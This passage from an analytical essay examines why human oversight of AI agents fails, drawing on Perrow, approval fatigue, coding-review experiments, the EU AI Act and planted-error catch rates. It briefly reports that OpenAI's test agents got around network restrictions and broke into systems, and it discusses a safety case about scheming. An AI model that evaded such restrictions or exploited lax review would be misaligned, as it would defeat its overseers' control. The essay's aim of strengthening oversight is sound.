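Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way companies now design and deploy agents makes people worse at overseeing them. An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can review them, and it repeatedly asks the user for permission to continue. After enough requests, users approve without paying close attention, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". Users' skills also fade from lack of practice, as Bainbridge warned.

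Oversight may also create a feedback loop, because developers often train or evaluate AI systems using people's reactions to them. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favor output that is easy to skim rather than output that is correct. Unlike Perrow's design engineers, AI developers can collect data on every approval. But a careless approval looks the same as a careful one, so developers could conclude from the data that a bad design is working.

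*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and its evidence for lasting harm is still limited. That evidence comes partly from users' own reports and from an early study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI, which is a different task from overseeing an agent. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, frequent users of agents were no worse at fixing silent defects than infrequent users, but 36 participants are too few to rule out a difference.

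To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn. Participants in the coding experiment fixed 28 percent of silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. They made about as many checks in both rounds, but the checks were better targeted in the second. Their confidence, however, was no more reliable a guide to whether they were right than it had been in the first round.

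### Limits of attention and choices by managers

Some of these failures would probably occur in any organization. Participants in the coding experiment had no boss or production quota, and they still missed most of the silent defects. Several said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher, so a good employer might get better results, but probably not perfect ones. The NTSB reached a similar view of monitoring in general, citing research showing that people are worse at noticing failures when a system rarely fails. A more reliable system can therefore be harder to oversee.

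Other failures came from decisions that managers could have made differently. Uber chose to put one person in each car, leave the camera recordings mostly unwatched and disable Volvo's automatic emergency braking. People are bad at monitoring, and Uber made that weakness dangerous by relying on a human monitor as its main protection.

The evidence about incentives is weaker. Uber's staffing change is a clear case of an organization expanding its output by reducing oversight. Mitchell and colleagues argue that productivity targets discourage scrutiny, but they don't document a workplace where this happened, and neither experiment varied the pressure on participants. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, some of whom said they checked less when in a hurry. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how much an employer's targets matter.

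### When oversight works

Overseers do much better when they know that something is wrong. Participants in the coding experiment readily identified errors that made the checks fail. They also fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came directly after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

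The Uber driver also responded when the car warned her. About 19 minutes before the crash, an alert signaled that the software was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later, even though her phone was streaming the show. A warning 1.2 seconds before the impact would probably have come too late. But the car had been tracking an object near its path for more than four seconds by then, so an earlier warning might have given her time to react.

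Expertise helps as well. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the silent defects and beginners 17 percent, although one group had only seven people and the other six.

### How overseers differ from Perrow's operators

Many overseers also use the system they oversee. Perrow's boiler technicians had to live with a design that benefited other people, whereas a programmer who has to check a coding agent's work also benefits from its speed. The pressure to approve the work can therefore come from the programmer's own deadline as well as from a manager. A missed error may then harm somebody else, such as a customer who runs the software. Perrow's "externality" still applies, but the overseer now shares in the gain from it.

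Overseers also differ widely in status. Some are well-paid programmers who can choose or configure their tools. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers' oversight could begin while they were setting up an agent and planning its work, long before there was any code to check. These programmers are more like Perrow's pilots, whose standing gave them a say in design, than the Navy's boiler crews, who had no such opportunity. The 254 safety drivers Uber employed in Tempe were closer to the boiler crews, since they did a monitoring job that other people had designed.

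The third difference, and the hardest to fit into Perrow's account, is that an overseer may know less than the AI system about the task. Perrow's operators usually knew something that the designers did not, because they ran the equipment every day. One participant in the coding experiment understood what the program was supposed to produce but not all of the code, and so accepted the code and ran the tests. In the drone experiment, people did best when the AI left them nothing to decide. Better displays and more authority would have helped Perrow's operators use what they knew. They would help less if the overseer can't tell whether the system is right, and an overseer with more authority might sometimes overrule the system when it is right.

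## What would give the overseer's needs more weight?

Perrow thought top managers could get better designs if they wanted them, but not simply by ordering engineers to consider human factors. The only benefit he saw in a written order was legal support for managers who later wanted to discipline someone. He instead recommended unobtrusive control, which means shaping the assumptions behind people's decisions. A designer who already assumes that operators matter will think of them in the many small choices that no order covers.

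### Perrow's remedies

Most of his suggestions were inexpensive. Managers could seat human factors engineers near the designers, so that the two groups would talk informally and get to know each other. They could raise the human factors group's status by sending promising design engineers to work there for a time and making it known that the posting was essential to their training. They could also invite a human factors engineer to meetings about specifications. Even if she said nothing, designers and vendors would see that management wanted her there.

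Perrow also proposed formal requirements. Contracts could make vendors certify that they had considered human factors and explain how. Relevant designs could require a human factors engineer's signature, which would let the engineer refuse a design rather than only advise on it. He expected designers and vendors to resist or evade such rules for three or four years, until they believed management was serious.

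Perrow also proposed remedies that would show designers the results of their work. Operators would take part in design reviews, and designers would run their own equipment for a while or at least watch it in use. Equipment would come with a one-page questionnaire that operators could mail back anonymously, and managers would make sure the designers knew about it. His model was the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the research organization Battelle ran for NASA. NASA had learned that the system lacked credibility unless reports were anonymous and a body outside government ran it.

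Nearly all of these remedies depend on the top managers whom Perrow blamed for the problem. Those managers have little reason to adopt the remedies if they are rewarded for other things. Perrow suggested that human factors engineers could publicize their lack of support and get others to put pressure on management, though he admitted that this would be hard in defense contracting.

He also had no evidence that the remedies worked. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later imposed something like compulsory review when it required plants, after Three Mile Island, to check their control rooms for human factors problems. But plants also changed their training and emergency procedures in those years, so the effect of the reviews is hard to isolate.

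### Who speaks for the overseer?

Staff who work on "responsible AI", which covers concerns such as fairness, privacy and transparency, are in some ways the successors of Perrow's human factors engineers. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies. The ethics staff could not require changes before a launch. Product managers controlled the time and money, and product teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when any change might delay the release.

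They also had trouble proving their case. One intern's team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving its product unchanged than by making it less engaging, but the intern never saw such concrete evidence. Another interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Perrow's engineer at Boeing, who had to measure the knobs on three other aircraft, faced a similar burden of proof.

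The ethics staff seem worse off than Perrow's engineers in two ways. Their companies reorganized so often that the intern had three bosses in three months. Such reorganizations break up the personal ties that several of Perrow's remedies rely on. Speaking up could also be risky. One man left his employer because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel a launch, without the seniority or protection to do it safely.

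Their formal position has improved since then. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. The earlier studies found individual volunteers, while the more recent ones describe dedicated jobs, routine fairness tests and oversight boards. But more than 120 studies, from all periods, reported that companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Teams were understaffed, and others set their timelines and budgets. Most of this evidence comes from interviews with practitioners, who have an interest in saying they need more support, and only two studies ran controlled experiments.

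The review contains some support for Perrow's view of rewards. Some companies counted good documentation in employees' performance evaluations, and employees kept documenting even though it was laborious. Work on explaining AI decisions also gained support when customers visibly asked for it. Customer demand could help overseers, because the organizations that employ them are often the AI developer's customers.

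However, responsible-AI staff mostly speak for the people an AI system might harm, not for the person assigned to check it. An overseer who needs a clearer display or twice as long per case may have no advocate. Designers and user researchers would be the natural advocates, but Deng and colleagues found that companies are short of them.

Safety researchers at the leading AI developers may have more standing. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic. Hubinger said publicly that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, and kept the job. This shows that a senior researcher can criticize the company, but not that one can stop a release.

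Channels for complaints exist, but they don't do what Perrow's questionnaire was meant to do. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer's policy lets any employee raise concerns but guarantees neither anonymity nor protection from retaliation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) leaves open whether whistleblower protections should cover contractors. Whistleblowing also suits misconduct better than ordinary bad design. An overseer with a confusing screen has no scandal to report, but a developer could learn what to fix from a hundred complaints about confusing screens.

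Small reports can matter for serious incidents too. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and another company's. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on both the companies that develop AI systems (providers) and the organizations that use them (deployers). Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and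 support. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight is supposed to reduce the risks that technical safeguards do not remove. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027.

In Perrow's terms, Article 14 is addressed to the design engineer and Article 26 to top management. They go further than his contract terms, because a regulator can enforce them even if the customer doesn't care. But neither article specifies how many minutes a case needs or how many cases one person can handle.

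The Act is also a written order, and Perrow expected written orders to achieve little. Earlier laws have had mixed results. Deng and colleagues found four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities. Privacy came first in all four, which Deng and colleagues attribute largely to privacy laws. These laws seem to have changed what practitioners considered important, much as unobtrusive control is supposed to. But in finance, hiring and health care, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws also apply, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement without assigning people who knew how to do it.

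Forms and checklists can have the same problem. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) set out to improve one organization's templates and audit procedures, but concluded that practitioners' resistance to using them was the bigger problem. This is only one case, but it fits Perrow's view that a rule has little effect on people who still think the matter is unimportant.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) summarizes a stronger objection that Amba Kak and Ben Green made in 2021. They argued that a duty of human oversight can do harm, because it can help an intrusive or harmful system win approval when it should have faced more scrutiny. The duty also supplies someone to blame when the system fails, so the law would create moral crumple zones.

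A fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016 shows that merely requiring people to monitor a system can achieve little. In its first statement, Tesla stressed that drivers using Autopilot had to stay engaged with their hands on the wheel, but the NTSB found that the design allowed them to disengage for long periods. Dobbe argues that the remedy is to change the conditions that permit this, since operator error is a product of the operator's environment.

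Kak and Green's objection is strongest against rules that an organization can satisfy by having a person present. Article 26 also requires that the person have authority and support, but it is hard to find out whether a particular overseer has them.

### Testing whether a reviewer can review

An organization can record a review as complete even if the reviewer had no real chance of finding a mistake. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call this "fictional human oversight". They propose testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to judge for themselves. Under their proposal, a company would set a minimum review time for safety-critical decisions and give reviewers the original evidence as well as the AI's summary. It would also decide in advance which failures should stop a release. The paper is a perspective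 piece, and they did not test the proposal.

In one of their measures, the organization plants known errors among the cases and counts how many the reviewers catch. This is more informative than the approval rate, which is high both when the AI is very good and when the reviewers aren't checking its work. Dissanayake and colleagues measured participants in much the same way in their coding experiment.

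Planted errors can make reviewers look better than they are, though, if the AI's own errors are harder to spot. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives a way to check this for software. Suppose an AI makes a mistake in 10 percent of cases and a reviewer misses 20 percent of planted errors. If the two fail independently, 2 percent of cases will contain a mistake that the reviewer misses. But the cases that are hard for the AI may also be hard for the reviewer. If the reviewer misses 60 percent of the AI's own mistakes, that figure rises to 6 percent. Ghanem's measure is the ratio of the two miss rates, which here is 60 divided by 20, or 3. A ratio of 1 would mean that the reviewer fails independently of the AI.

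Ghanem points out that a reviewer who reads the AI's answer first is less independent. An organization could ask reviewers to judge some cases before they see the AI's decision. This takes longer, but it also gives them practice at the task, and Bainbridge thought people who only monitor would lose that practice.

A catch rate would give the overseer's advocates a number, which is the kind of evidence Perrow's design engineers trusted. Perrow was wary of relying on numbers and wanted managers to support human factors work even when it was hard to quantify. A catch rate would also likely run into a problem that Ali and colleagues describe with fairness tools. When ethics staff recommended the tools, engineers asked whether they had to reach a score of 80 percent or 85 percent, and often there was no clear answer.

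Managers could also use a low catch rate to discipline reviewers, which would again put the blame on operator error. They would learn more by changing the reviewers' working conditions. If the same people catch many more errors with ten minutes per case than with two, the schedule is at fault. If extra time, training and evidence make no difference, the task may be too difficult for them.

Planted errors reveal little about authority, because a reviewer may spot a mistake and still not dare to hold up the work. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that companies publish how many decisions changed after someone challenged them, and whether anyone has ever used or tested the power to stop a system. They also want the challenge to come from someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the decision going ahead. As an example of protection, they cite the cord on a Toyota assembly line, which any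 worker can pull to stop the factory without punishment.

### Outside evaluators

The human factors engineers Perrow described had little power, partly because they depended on the managers they were trying to influence. Outside evaluators could be more independent. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed their companies in September 2026 to giving evaluators permanent, employee-level access.

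Some evaluators already publish their findings. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and published its original review and an update. Publishing is easier for an outsider than for Perrow's engineers, who would have been criticizing their own employer. However, Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that with most AI developers, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

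So far these evaluators have studied AI models and how companies manage them, but have paid little attention to overseers' working conditions. OpenAI had outside groups test GPT-5 for abilities such as deception and hacking. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents inside four companies would act against their developers' intentions. Either kind of assessment could miss an overseer who has too many cases to check.

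One outside review came closer. Google DeepMind had published a safety case, a structured argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they report that the safety case did not identify the teams that would use the model or the oversight that would apply to them.

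The safety case also assumed that ordinary oversight prevents people from causing severe harm unless they are extremely good at hiding what they do. The reviewers found little evidence for this and gave counterexamples. In 2012, for instance, nobody at the trading firm Knight Capital was hiding anything when the firm released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost it over $460 million. An evaluator who can question this assumption could also ask how many cases each overseer handles and how many planted errors they catch.

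### The cost of review, and systems nobody can supervise

Companies buy AI largely for its speed, and proper review reduces that speed. If an agent makes 200 changes a day and each takes 15 minutes to check, one day's output needs 50 hours of review, which is full-time work for more than six people. The company can hire those reviewers, slow the agent down or check less carefully. The last option is the easiest to hide, because the record still shows that a person approved every change. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI developers publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it. Deployers could publish similar figures for each overseer's workload.

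This objection is a good argument against reviewing everything equally. Kasneci and Kasneci would automate low-risk actions, ask a person to confirm medium-risk ones and require independent verification for high-risk ones. Automation alone can do well when results are easy to check. Ghanem cites a 2025 security competition that banned human involvement. The AI systems found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and produced accepted repairs for 68 percent of those they found.

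It also matters whether somebody can undo a mistake. Perrow recommended equipment with built-in delays and reversible steps, so that operators had time to notice a problem and recover from it. An agent that drafts changes for later release leaves more time for review than one that acts immediately. At Knight Capital, finding the fault an hour after the release would have been too late.

For some systems, no affordable amount of review may be enough. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that human oversight is sometimes impossible, and Bainbridge had said much the same about monitoring a computer's decisions. A company could find this out before deploying the system. If well-trained reviewers with enough time and evidence still miss too many serious errors, the company should not rely on them as a safeguard. It could limit the system to reversible actions, find another reliable check or decide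 not to deploy it.

Few people inside a company are in a position to recommend that a feature not use AI. Several of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed described a case in which that was the right answer, but it is hard to say for someone whose influence comes from helping product teams make a better product. Perrow's required signature would help more here than his informal remedies, provided that management accepted a refusal to sign.
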